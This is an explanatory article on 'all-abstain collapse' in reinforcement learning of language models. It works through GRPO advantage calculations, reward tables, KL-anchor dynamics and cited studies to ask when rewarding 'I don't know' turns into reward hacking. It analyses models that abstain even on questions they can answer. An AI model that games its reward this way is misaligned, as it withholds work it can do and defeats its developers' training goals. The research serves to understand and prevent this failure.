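# Reward hacking by abstention: when a guaranteed reward for "uncertain" replaces solving the task

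## Why models are paid to say "I don't know"

After a large language model has been trained on a great deal of text, developers commonly refine it with reinforcement learning. The model answers practice questions, a grader scores each answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Answers are usually graded as right or wrong. Some training schemes also give a fixed score, between those for right and wrong answers, to any output that declines to answer, such as "uncertain" or "I don't know". Such an output is called an abstention, and its score is the abstention reward.

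The reward for abstaining is meant to stop the model from guessing. On hard tasks, a fixed reward has sometimes driven models to abstain on nearly every question, including questions they could answer. Some researchers count this all-abstain collapse as reward hacking, the broad term for behaviour that earns high reward while defeating the purpose of the people who set the reward.

### Guessing never loses

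The case for rewarding a model when it abstains starts from a fault in ordinary grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a test asks for a stranger's birthday, a random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while an abstention has no chance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading is a main reason language models keep producing hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

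A binary grader gives every response either 0 or 1 and gives every abstention 0. For a test-taker who doesn't know which answer is right, the expected score of an answer is the probability they assign to its being right. At least one answer has a probability above zero, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues say, but the result holds for any beliefs the test-taker has. A model that can search the web has the same incentive to guess whenever its search fails.

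Binary grading is also very common. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use it, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score each response from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

Two results in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the same research, show how the scoring rule can change a ranking. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent of questions, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1 percent, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers puts o4-mini two points ahead. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4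 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the instructions of mainstream benchmarks. The instructions would state a confidence level t and tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a mistake loses t/(1−t) points while "I don't know" loses none. School exams have long done something similar; the paper's examples include the Indian JEE and the American SAT in earlier years.

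Stating the stakes may not be enough, though. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave eleven leading models benchmark questions with explicit permission to abstain and a stated penalty for errors, which they raised in steps from 1 to 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1 percent of questions and still got more than 10 percent wrong. At the higher penalties, many would have scored better by never answering. Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that training has to supply the incentive. OpenAI's figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini suggest that some models abstain more often, but they are consistent with that conclusion because they don't show that a prompt alone produced the difference.

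### Rewards, groups and the anchor

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Training shifts probability towards outputs that earn a high reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the usual method for mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. A program compares the final answer with a known solution and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" matches no solution, so it earns the same 0 as a wrong answer, which is also the fault of binary tests. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a binary reward, and abstention quickly fell to almost nothing.

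Many of these experiments use a training method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the current policy produces a group of G answers, and each answer i receives a reward r_i. The method then computes the answer's advantage, which measures how the answer did against the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

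Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A limit on the size of each step keeps a single group from changing the policy too much. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so an answer can have a positive advantage only if another answer to the same question has a negative one.

For example, a group of four answers might contain one right answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know". Under the binary reward, these earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. The update therefore penalizes the honest abstention as much as each wrong answer.

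The original form of GRPO also subtracts a penalty, called the KL anchor, from the objective. The penalty is β·KL(π‖π_ref), where π is the policy in training, π_ref is a reference policy, normally the model as it was at the start, and β sets the penalty's weight. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart the two policies are. It is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the output to π_ref's. It equals zero when the policies agree and grows as they separate. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, argue that the anchor does not keep the model from falling silent, even though a model fresh from ordinary training usually answers nearly everything. Some versions of the method, such as *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), leave the anchor out to save memory.

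### Two reward tables and one threshold

Researchers who want models to keep abstaining after training write the three-way reward in one of two forms. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies the first, in which a wrong answer gets 0 and an abstention gets r_u, a value between 0 and 1. In the second, used by Mohamadi and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, an abstention gets 0 and a wrong answer gets −λ, where λ is the error penalty.

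| Output | Abstention-reward form | Error-penalty form |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | +1 |
| Abstention | r_u | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −λ |

The first looks like a bribe for silence and the second like a fine for mistakes, but they are the same rule in different units. Add λ to every entry of the right-hand column, then divide by 1+λ:

- right answer: (1 + λ)/(1 + λ) = 1
- abstention: (0 + λ)/(1 + λ) = λ/(1+λ)
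- wrong answer: (−λ + λ)/(1 + λ) = 0

This is the left-hand column with r_u = λ/(1+λ), or equivalently λ = r_u/(1−r_u). Adding a constant to every reward, or dividing every reward by the same positive number, does not change which policy has the highest expected reward.

In GRPO, the two forms give identical advantages, because subtracting the group's mean removes the added constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale. Some related methods subtract the mean but skip the division, so rewards in the error-penalty form stay spread 1+λ times as widely as in the other form. With λ = 4.5 and the same β, this makes the KL penalty in effect 5.5 times weaker relative to the rewards.

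The threshold at which answering begins to pay follows directly. Let p be the model's chance of being right on a given question. In the abstention-reward form, answering earns p·1 + (1−p)·0 = p on average, and abstaining earns r_u for certain, so answering pays more exactly when p > r_u. In the error-penalty form, answering earns p − λ(1−p), which exceeds zero exactly when

p > λ/(1+λ).

This value is the break-even probability. Che and colleagues credit the rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970 in a paper on pattern recognition with an option to reject. It also matches the confidence level in Kalai and colleagues' proposal, where the penalty t/(1−t) puts the break-even point at t. (They print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75; their formula gives 3.)

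An abstention reward of 0.5 therefore means "answer if you are more likely right than wrong", and the settings in the experiments cover a wide range on either side of it:

| Error penalty λ | Abstention reward r_u, equal to the break-even probability | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | Zeng and colleagues |
| 1 | 0.50 | Wei and colleagues; Mohamadi and colleagues; Zeng and colleagues |
| 4 | 0.80 | Zeng and colleagues |
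| 4.5 | about 0.82 | Che and colleagues, in simulations |
| 20 | about 0.95 | Mohamadi and colleagues, as their highest setting |

Mohamadi and colleagues suggest setting λ according to how serious mistakes are in a particular use. They suggest 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where a model should then answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 99 percent. Increasing λ changes this confidence threshold more at low values than at high ones. Going from 1 to 4.5 raises the threshold by 32 percentage points, while going from 20 to 100 raises it by only about 4.

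If abstention earns a reward r_u of 0.5, the rewards in the group of four become 1 for the right answer, 0.5 for the "I don't know" and 0 for each error, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.415. The right answer's advantage is +1.51, the abstention's is +0.30, and each error's is −0.90. The abstention's advantage was negative before and is now positive. Wei and colleagues make the same point with a group of two, one abstention and one hallucination. The binary reward gives both the same score, so the update treats them alike, while the three-way reward favours the abstention, as its designers intended.

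### Abstaining classifiers before language models

Researchers had trouble setting the right incentive for abstention before it was used in language models. In 2019 two groups built image classifiers with an extra output that meant "abstain", and both found that the network could learn to abstain on every image. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, wanted a network to set aside training images with unreliable labels, and penalized each abstention with weight α. They warned that with a very small α the classifier "may abstain on everything with impunity". They also argued that under any fixed α the share of abstentions drifts in the long run to either 0 or 1, and their runs with fixed values showed this tendency. They therefore trained the network for some time without abstention, then started α low and raised it every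 epoch (one pass through the training data). This kept the network from abstaining on everything, though very long training could still end with no abstentions at all. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treated classification as a bet. Their loss function counts probability placed on abstaining as worth 1/o of the same probability placed on the right class, where o is the payoff of a winning bet. They proved that a gambler should always abstain if o is below 1 and never abstain if o exceeds the number of classes. Yet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their networks learned only to abstain whenever o was below 6.3. They solved this by first training the networks for a hundred epochs in the ordinary way.

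### Whether "reward hacking" is the right name

In the usual account, reward hacking requires a gap between the training reward and the result the designers want. The policy finds outputs that earn high reward but achieve that result badly. Whether a model that abstains too much fits this account depends on whether it abstains when its chance of answering correctly is above or below the break-even probability.

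If a model has a 20 percent chance of answering a question correctly and the reward for abstaining is 0.5, answering earns only 0.2 on average, so abstaining is the best response to the reward as written. If the model's chance is this low on nearly every training question, abstaining on almost all of them is close to optimal, and a designer who dislikes that outcome has set the abstention reward too high. "Reward hacking" is a fair name for this case because the reward for abstaining is higher than the value the designer places on it.

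Above the break-even probability the name fits poorly. Imagine a test in which the model has a 90 percent chance on half the questions and a 20 percent chance on the other half, with λ = 4.5. Per question, the possible strategies earn on average:

- answer everything: 0.55 − 4.5 × 0.45 = −1.475
- abstain on everything: 0
- answer only the easier half: ½ × (0.9 − 4.5 × 0.1) = +0.225

A model that ends up abstaining on every question earns 0.225 points per question less than it could have, measured by the same score it was trained on. Training has failed to find the better policy, rather than the model having exploited the reward. A developer who watches only the average reward could easily miss this, because the reward rises from −1.475 to 0 and the shortfall is small by comparison.

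The *Deep Gamblers* result on CIFAR-10 is a clear example of such a failure. Liu and colleagues' theorem shows that abstaining on every input is the best strategy only when the payoff o is below 1, and they tried no value below 2 on that dataset. A network given ordinary training first, then trained with o = 2.2, misclassified about 6 percent of the test images when made to label all of them. The preliminary training changed only the network's starting point, not the loss function or the payoff, so the payoff cannot by itself explain why networks without that training abstained instead of learning to classify.

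The two research groups that have studied the collapse in language models most closely describe it in opposite terms. Zeng and colleagues call it reward hacking, meaning that the model claims uncertainty as a shortcut to reward without difficult reasoning. But neither reward table penalizes reasoning, so the reward favours abstaining only when a longer attempt would not lift p, the model's chance of being right, above r_u. There is still a case for the term, because p can change during training. A developer who trains a model on hard mathematics wants p to rise, and a model that has stopped attempting the problems produces no right answers for the training to reinforce. Every abstention may be justified at the model's present ability while the run as a whole defeats its purpose, which is a real gap between the reward and the developer's intention. Zeng and colleagues observed the collapse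 on tasks where the model was usually wrong.

Che and colleagues distinguish the collapse from over-optimization, in which a policy raises an imperfect score while the real objective gets worse. They write that the score in their setting "*is* the deployment utility", so there is no gap between the two for a policy to exploit. This is right if λ matches the real harm of an error, which is a strong assumption outside a theoretical model. Kalai and colleagues want penalties of this kind in every major benchmark, but they consider it impractical to match them to real harms, which vary with the problem, the application and the users. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds instead. An abstention reward that an experimenter picks from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 is surely somewhat arbitrary too.

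"All-abstain collapse" is the safer name for the outcome in which a model abstains on every question. "Reward hacking" is best kept for cases where the reward for abstaining exceeds what an abstention is worth to the designer. To identify those cases, one has to know how often the model would have been right on the questions it declined, as well as how many it declined. A forced-answer test measures this by removing the option to abstain and grading the model's answers.

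## Theory: how a sure payment wins within a group of answers

GRPO scores an abstention against the other outputs in its group, so the mix of outputs determines whether abstaining becomes more or less likely. Zeng and colleagues derive this effect in an appendix to *UCPO*. Their derivation covers two ways a fixed reward for abstaining can fail: it can dominate training, or it can discourage abstention.

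### The advantage of one abstention

Let P_r, P_w and P_u be the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in a group. They add up to 1. With rewards of 1, 0 and r_u, the group's mean reward is

μ = P_r + r_u·P_u

The variance is the mean of the squared rewards minus the square of the mean:

σ² = P_r + r_u²·P_u − μ²

An abstention's advantage is (r_u − μ)/σ, which works out as

A_u = [r_u(1 − P_u) − P_r] / σ

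The standard deviation σ is positive whenever the rewards in the group differ, so an abstention's advantage has the same sign as the numerator. The numerator equals (1 − P_u)(r_u − a), where 1 − P_u is the share of outputs that answer and a = P_r/(1 − P_u) is their accuracy. An abstention therefore has a positive advantage exactly when a is below r_u. This is the break-even rule with the accuracy of a handful of samples in place of the model's true chance p of being right.

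*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) derives the same expression, without the division by σ, for any case where a guaranteed reward competes with an attempt that may fail. Without the division, the average push has the desired sign. Over many groups with the same number of answers, a averages to p, so abstaining gains on a question only if p is below r_u. The problems come from the size of the push and from dividing by σ.

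### When abstentions outweigh right answers

Zeng and colleagues next add up the advantages of each kind of output. In a group of G outputs, the right answers have a total of G·P_r(1 − μ)/σ and the abstentions a total of G·P_u(r_u − μ)/σ. The abstentions have the larger total when

P_r[P_w + P_u(2 − r_u)] < r_u·P_u(1 − P_u)

In the simplest model of a policy, with one adjustable score for each kind of output, an update changes each score in proportion to the total advantage of outputs of that kind. If abstentions have a larger total advantage than right answers, the ratio of abstentions to right answers rises, even if both become more common as wrong answers become rarer.

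Take a group of eight with 1 right answer, 2 abstentions and 5 wrong answers. With r_u = 0.8 the rewards have a mean of 0.325 and a standard deviation of 0.424. The right answer's advantage is 0.675/0.424 = 1.59. Each abstention's is 0.475/0.424 = 1.12, so the two together come to 2.24. Smaller abstention rewards change the balance:

| r_u | Right answer | Two abstentions together | Five wrong answers together |
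|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +2.55 | +0.15 | −2.71 |
| 0.5 | +2.12 | +1.41 | −3.54 |
| 0.8 | +1.59 | +2.24 | −3.84 |

A single right answer always has a larger advantage than a single abstention, because its reward is 1 and the abstention's is lower. Abstentions can outweigh right answers only by being more numerous. This happens easily on a hard question, where the model can always answer "uncertain" but may find the right answer only once in dozens of tries.

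For any positive r_u, the inequality holds once P_r is small enough, so Zeng and colleagues conclude that abstentions dominate training on hard tasks. But in a real group of eight answers, P_r is either zero or at least one eighth. Across all possible groups of eight, abstentions can outweigh even a single right answer only if r_u is above 0.55. At the common setting of 0.5, they dominate only in groups with no right answer.

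### Groups without a right answer

Suppose the group has 2 abstentions and 6 wrong answers. The mean is r_u/4 and the standard deviation is 0.433·r_u, so each abstention's advantage is

(r_u − 0.25·r_u) / (0.433·r_u) = 1.73

In a group with no right answer, the size of the abstention reward r_u cancels out. A reward of 0.01 produces the same push as one of 0.8, because dividing by σ rescales any gap between two reward values to the same width. (Some implementations add a tiny constant to σ, so the cancellation fails for rewards about as small as that constant.) Zeng and colleagues write that a smaller r_u "can delay the cascade", but it can do so only through groups that contain a right answer.

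The same cancellation produces a feedback. When right answers are very rare, an abstention's advantage is close to √((1 − P_u)/P_u), and the abstentions' total, divided by the size of the group, is close to √(P_u(1 − P_u)). That quantity grows until P_u reaches one half. For a group of eight with no right answer the figures are:

| Abstentions in the group | Advantage of each abstention | Total for all abstentions | Advantage of each wrong answer |
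|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | +3.46 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | +4.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | +3.46 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | +2.65 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | (none) |

An update on a group with one abstention makes abstaining more likely, so the next group for a similar question tends to have two, and the total push toward abstaining grows. Once more than half the answers are abstentions, the total push shrinks but stays positive, while each wrong answer gets a more negative advantage. When all eight answers abstain, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the question provides no further training signal.

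If all eight answers in a group are wrong and none is an abstention, every advantage is also zero. The feedback therefore needs a few abstentions to start. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, they come from the prompt, which instructs the model not to guess and to output "uncertain" if it has any doubt.

Zeng and colleagues add that nothing in a fixed reward reverses the push toward abstention before the model abstains on everything. This is true if the model's accuracy stays below r_u. But if its remaining answers become accurate enough, A_u changes sign and training starts to make abstention less likely. Whether that happens before the model abstains on everything depends on how fast it learns.

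### How often such groups occur

How much this matters depends on how often groups contain no right answer. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted such groups in *KARL*. They sampled eight responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any abstention training, using two collections of factual questions, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. They then sorted the groups by the kinds of output they contained. They set aside groups with only one kind, where all advantages are zero, and groups with right and wrong answers but no abstentions, which don't directly teach the model anything about abstaining. Among the remaining groups, those with wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers dominated.

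Gao and colleagues point out that in every one of those groups, any abstention reward above the reward for a wrong answer gives abstaining a positive advantage. They call the result an "abstention trap", in which the policy shifts towards abstaining early in training, before it can learn what it is able to answer. The count explains this early shift. However, it is a share of only the groups that affect abstention, and it describes the models at the start of training, not how the mix changes later.

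The count doesn't necessarily indicate a problem, because a model that hasn't been trained to abstain probably does so mostly on questions it can't answer. Its abstentions will then usually be grouped with wrong answers, where the designer intended to reward them. The reward does harm only if the model also starts abstaining on questions it can answer, or if the answers in the group don't reflect how well the model can answer the question.

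The second is chance. Suppose each answer a model attempts has a 20 percent chance of being correct, and a group contains two abstentions and six answers. The probability that all six answers are wrong is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. So in about a quarter of such groups, the model gets the same training signal as it would on a question it can never answer correctly.

### What the division does to the threshold

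Without the division by σ, groups that happen to contain several right answers push back against abstention hard enough to cancel out the effect of chance. Dividing by σ can upset this balance, because a group with no right answer then pushes towards abstention at full strength, however small the reward for abstaining.

The effect can be calculated for groups with two abstentions and six answers. If r_u is 0.2 and the model's chance of being right, p, is 0.25, answering has a slightly higher expected reward than abstaining. Subtracting only the group mean gives an abstention an average advantage of 0.75 × (0.2 − 0.25), or about −0.04, which correctly favours answering. If the advantage is also divided by each group's standard deviation, its average over the possible numbers of right answers is about +0.17, which favours abstaining. The division raises the value of p above which answering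 is favoured from 0.20 to about 0.30.

With an abstention reward of 0.8, the same calculation lowers the threshold from 0.80 to about 0.70. The division moves the threshold towards 0.5 from either side, and moves it further as abstentions become more common. When seven of the eight outputs abstain, the one answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, so the threshold is exactly 0.5 whatever r_u is. Che and colleagues derived this limit for the error-penalty form, where the division in effect replaces the designer's penalty with a penalty of 1 when few outputs answer.

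This complicates the usual advice to lower r_u if a model abstains too much. If a designer sets r_u to 0.2 to make abstention a last resort, the rule becomes stricter about answering as abstention spreads, whereas at 0.8 it becomes more lenient.

Bottman and Oblomkov calculated a similar shift for one of their own models, which attempted logic problems and succeeded on 77 percent of its attempts. Without the division, abstaining has the higher expected reward once the guaranteed reward exceeds 0.77 of the reward for success. They calculated that with the division, attempting would keep its advantage until the guaranteed reward was as large as the full reward. The reason is the reverse of the one above: in many groups every attempt succeeds, and the division magnifies the small gap between the reward for success and the guaranteed reward. They trained all their models without the division,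 so they did not test this prediction.

### How a capable model loses the habit

The formula for A_u can also work against abstention. The advantage is negative when

P_r > [r_u/(1 − r_u)]·P_w

A model reaches the boundary with one right answer for every four wrong ones when r_u = 0.2, and with four right answers for every wrong one when r_u = 0.8. As the model improves and P_w falls, it crosses this boundary on more questions. Zeng and colleagues call this "Majoritarian Suppression" and blame it for models that remain overconfident despite a reward for admitting doubt.

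In a group with 6 right answers, 1 wrong answer and 1 abstention, with r_u = 0.5, the mean reward is 0.81. The advantages are +0.54 for each right answer, −0.90 for the abstention and −2.33 for the wrong answer. The abstention's negative advantage is in one sense appropriate, because six of the seven answers were right and so the model should have answered.

Zeng and colleagues object that such an abstention may be "locally rational". They are right that it may be, because models in these experiments reason before they choose to answer or abstain, and a single line of reasoning can go wrong on a question the model usually gets right. Suppose the reasoning before this abstention had gone wrong, leaving the model only a 20 percent chance of reaching the right answer. Abstaining was then the better choice, but it still received a negative advantage.

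Training may not remove such abstentions even though their advantage is negative, because the outcome depends on how abstaining compares with answering from the same point. Answering would have given an average advantage of about −1.31, which is worse than the −0.90 for abstaining. Training therefore makes that whole line of reasoning less likely, but within it still favours abstaining.

The more serious danger for a capable model is that abstentions become too rare to appear in the samples. An output that is never sampled receives no advantage, positive or negative. When Gao and colleagues first trained a model with purely binary rewards, abstentions vanished, and a second stage that rewarded them did not bring them back.

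### Does abstaining save the model the effort of reasoning?

Neither reward table includes a penalty for reasoning. Zeng and colleagues' description of the collapse, in which the model "bypasses the cognitive cost of reasoning" in favour of a guaranteed reward, is therefore mostly wrong for these models, though it could fit a student who hands in a blank paper.

The model receives the same reward, r_u, whether it writes "uncertain" alone or after a thousand tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or a piece of one). Zeng and colleagues do prompt the model to reason step by step before it answers or says "uncertain".

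When the reward does not penalize token use, skipping the reasoning cannot increase the expected reward. For example, a model might solve a question 40 percent of the time and be able to tell, from working through it, whether its solution is sound. With r_u = 0.5, abstaining at once earns 0.5. Reasoning first, then answering if the solution is sound and abstaining otherwise, earns an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the best policy is to reason first.

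Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, analyse a model that can abstain at any point in its reasoning for a fixed reward. Their rule stops the model when its expected reward from continuing falls below the reward for abstaining. The reward has no penalty for tokens, so it doesn't include the computation saved by stopping early, although a higher abstention reward does save more and wrong lines of reasoning tend to be longer than right ones. When they compare their rule with rules that decide at one fixed point, they also count the "option value of waiting", the reward lost by stopping early when the reasoning would have recovered.

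Two experiments show that a model can collapse into always abstaining even when it has no reasoning to avoid and faces no penalty for reasoning. Gao and colleagues trained their models on factual questions with no chain of thought, the written-out reasoning that usually precedes an answer, and limited each response to 64 tokens, so abstaining saved hardly any effort. With a fixed reward table, the Llama model still learned to abstain on every question in some runs.

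Bottman and Oblomkov did allow reasoning, with no penalty for length, on grade-school mathematics. They started from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that was right on 70 percent of the training problems it answered, which puts the break-even error penalty at 2.34. At four times that penalty, equivalent to r_u = 0.90, the model ended both runs abstaining on at least 99 percent of the test problems, including every problem the original model had solved in all eight attempts. These runs subtracted the mean but didn't divide by σ, so the collapse doesn't depend on that division.

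The same runs suggest that the model does avoid losing points on wrong answers while it learns to give right ones. In the harsh runs, its accuracy on the problems it answered climbed to 0.80 in one run and 0.77 in the other, but it stopped answering before it reached the 0.90 needed for answering to earn more than abstaining. In a milder run, at 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model needed only 0.75. It passed that level within 40 steps and was still answering 94 percent of the test problems at the end. Abstaining had the higher expected reward at the start in both settings, and the outcome depended on whether the model's accuracy passed the threshold before it stopped answering.

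Some training schemes do discourage long responses, either with an explicit length penalty or with a length cap, which can have a similar effect. Bottman and Oblomkov's runs cut off every response at 768 tokens and penalized any output without a readable final answer as if it were wrong, so a long solution risked being cut off and penalized. The GRPO objective in *UCPO* has a subtler bias, because it divides each output's contribution by the output's length. Each token of a 100-token abstention therefore gets ten times the weight of each token in a 1,000-token abstention with the same advantage. This can teach a model to abstain briefly, even though both abstentions earn the same reward.

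If models abstained in order to avoid reasoning, their responses should get shorter as abstention spreads. Some evidence on length comes from Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They trained two reasoning models on a mixture of sound problems and problems with a missing premise. Abstaining earned 1 on the defective problems and −1 on the sound ones, and length played no part in the reward. The average response, in tokens, changed as follows:

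| Model | Problems with missing information | Sound problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2,606 → 1,765 | 1,687 → 1,770 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 2,839 → 1,200 | 2,659 → 1,694 |

Responses to defective problems became much shorter even without a length penalty, so abstention and brevity go together. But the models had not stopped reasoning. Both still answered about 99 percent of the sound problems. On a separate set of very hard mathematics problems, the Qwen model's responses shrank from 44,000 tokens to 34,800, while the share it solved within eight attempts rose slightly, from 86.4 to 86.9 percent. This reward was also much safer than a fixed reward for every abstention, because abstaining on a sound problem lost a point, and neither model collapsed.

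Gu and colleagues then added an explicit length reward, a bonus or penalty of at most 0.1. It applied only to failures, favouring shorter responses when the model should have abstained but didn't, and longer ones when it failed to solve a sound problem. Responses to defective problems fell to about 350 tokens. This drop can't be attributed to the length reward alone, because the new scheme also required the model to judge first whether a problem could be answered and to stop at once if it couldn't.

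*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared a reward for accuracy alone, a reward for accuracy with a length penalty, and a reward designed to encourage efficient reasoning. Under all three, models became better at recognizing when to abstain, so penalizing length was not necessary for that improvement.

Reasoning can also disappear without a guaranteed reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that response length under plain GRPO fell almost to zero as the model learned to give terse answers without working anything out. Shorter responses during an all-abstain collapse would therefore not, alone, show that the model was abstaining to avoid the work.

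## Theory: how abstention spreads to questions the model can answer

In Bottman and Oblomkov's harsher runs, the model ended up abstaining even on problems it had originally solved in all eight attempts. The rewards within a single group can't explain this, because training discourages abstention when most answers in the group are right. The pressure to abstain must come from other questions. Che and colleagues offer a theory of how it spreads between questions and why the KL anchor doesn't stop it.

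### One factor in both forces

The theory reduces the choice between answering and abstaining to a single number v, called a gate. The model answers with probability

σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

A gate of 0 gives an even chance of answering, a gate of 2 gives about 88 percent, and a gate of −7 gives about 0.09 percent. In the error-penalty form, an answer earns m = p − λ(1 − p) on average and an abstention earns 0, so the expected reward on a question is σ(v)·m. Plain policy-gradient training changes v in proportion to the slope of this reward, which is σ'(v)·m, where

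σ'(v) = σ(v)·(1 − σ(v))

This factor peaks at 0.25 when the two choices are equally likely and shrinks towards zero as either becomes certain. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) had already proved that the training signal from a question nearly disappears when the model's outputs all earn nearly the same reward. This applies to a model that almost always abstains, because it almost always earns 0.

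What Che and colleagues add is that the anchor's pull carries the same factor. Let v₀ be the gate of the reference model. With only two choices, the divergence is

KL = σ(v)·log[σ(v)/σ(v₀)] + (1 − σ(v))·log[(1 − σ(v))/(1 − σ(v₀))]

Its slope with respect to the answer probability σ(v) is v − v₀. Multiplying by σ'(v), the rate at which that probability changes with the gate, gives a slope of σ'(v)·(v − v₀) with respect to the gate itself. The total force on the gate is therefore

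σ'(v)·[m − β(v − v₀)]

The bracket still contains a pull back towards v₀ that gets stronger with distance, but the factor outside the bracket shrinks exponentially while the distance grows only linearly.

Take the earlier example, in which the model has a 90 percent chance on half the questions and a 20 percent chance on the other half, with λ = 4.5. Answering everything earns −1.475 per question. If all the questions share one gate, which starts at an 88 percent answer rate, and β is 0.01, the forces are:

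| Answer rate | Gate v | Factor σ'(v) | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2.0 | 0.106 | −0.156 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.250 | −0.369 | +0.005 |
| 10% | −2.2 | 0.090 | −0.133 | +0.004 |
| 0.09% | −7.0 | 0.0009 | −0.0013 | +0.0001 |

The anchor is far too weak to stop the push toward abstention. The two forces would balance only at a gate of about −146, where the model would practically never answer.

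The anchor is weak because it compares the two policies only on outputs drawn from the policy in training. Once that policy stops answering, the missing answers no longer count, and the anchor penalizes only abstaining more often than the reference model did. If the reference abstained 12 percent of the time, a policy that always abstains has a divergence of log(1/0.12), or 2.12. With β = 0.01, that subtracts 0.02 points, while the starting policy was losing 1.30 points per question. Che and colleagues made the same comparison with figures based on a public leaderboard. Always abstaining beat the starting policy whenever β was below a limit, which fell from 0.139 to 0.041 as the starting answer rate rose from 80 to 99.9 percent. They give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β.

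*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) reaches a compatible result without modeling the training process. It derives the best policy under a reward with the usual KL penalty, weighted by β, and finds that a finite difference in reward is enough to put nearly all the probability on one strategy. If a model initially abstains 12 percent of the time, the formula gives 99 percent abstention once the reward for abstaining exceeds the reward for answering by 6.6β, or about 0.07 points when β = 0.01.

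### Three conditions for collapse

A weak anchor explains why nothing holds the gate up. It doesn't explain why the gate should fall on questions with a 90 percent chance of success, where m is positive. Che and colleagues state three conditions for that, each of them necessary within the class of policies they analyse:

- answering every question loses score on average, which means that average accuracy is below the break-even probability;
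- the questions share a bounded readout, the step that turns the model's internal signals into a gate value;
- abstaining is a discrete action that the model can choose during training.

A policy without a shared readout shows why the theory needs one. If every question has its own gate, each gate settles where its own bracket is zero, at v = v₀ + m/β. With β = 0.01, the gate of a 90 percent question rises to 47 and that of a 20 percent question falls to −338. Training then reproduces the break-even rule except in a band about 0.4 percentage points wide just below the threshold, where the model answers when it should abstain. The factor σ'(v) slows each gate's movement but can't change its direction, so a vanishing gradient alone does not make the model abstain on a question worth answering.

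In the theory's shared readout, each question's gate is v = c₀ + c₄·φ, where φ is a confidence signal between 0 and 1, c₄ is its weight and c₀ is a bias shared by all questions. The bias moves with the sum of the pushes from every question. In the example, each hard question pushes it down 7.6 times as strongly as each easy one pushes it up, because answering a hard question loses 3.4 points on average while answering an easy one gains 0.45. The bias therefore falls, which lowers the gate for easy questions too. The weight c₄ could separate the two kinds of question, but its gradient also contains the factor σ'(v), so it has to separate them before that factor becomes too small.

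In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a shared gate between answering and abstaining in ten language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each model's score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of an abstention. The difference predicted whether the full response would answer or abstain in 97.6 percent of cases. A small set of internal components, typically about 5 percent of the total, drove this difference, which makes a shared gate plausible. A small classifier that read those components separately decided when to abstain 12 percentage points more accurately than the difference did. The models therefore held information that could distinguish between questions but was lost in their ordinary readout. The study didn't train models with an abstention reward, so it doesn't show that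 rewarding abstention on one question makes a model more likely to abstain on another.

When abstaining is a discrete action, training can end with a model that always abstains and so receives no information about its answers. Che and colleagues propose removing this end state by requiring the model to answer every question and report its confidence.

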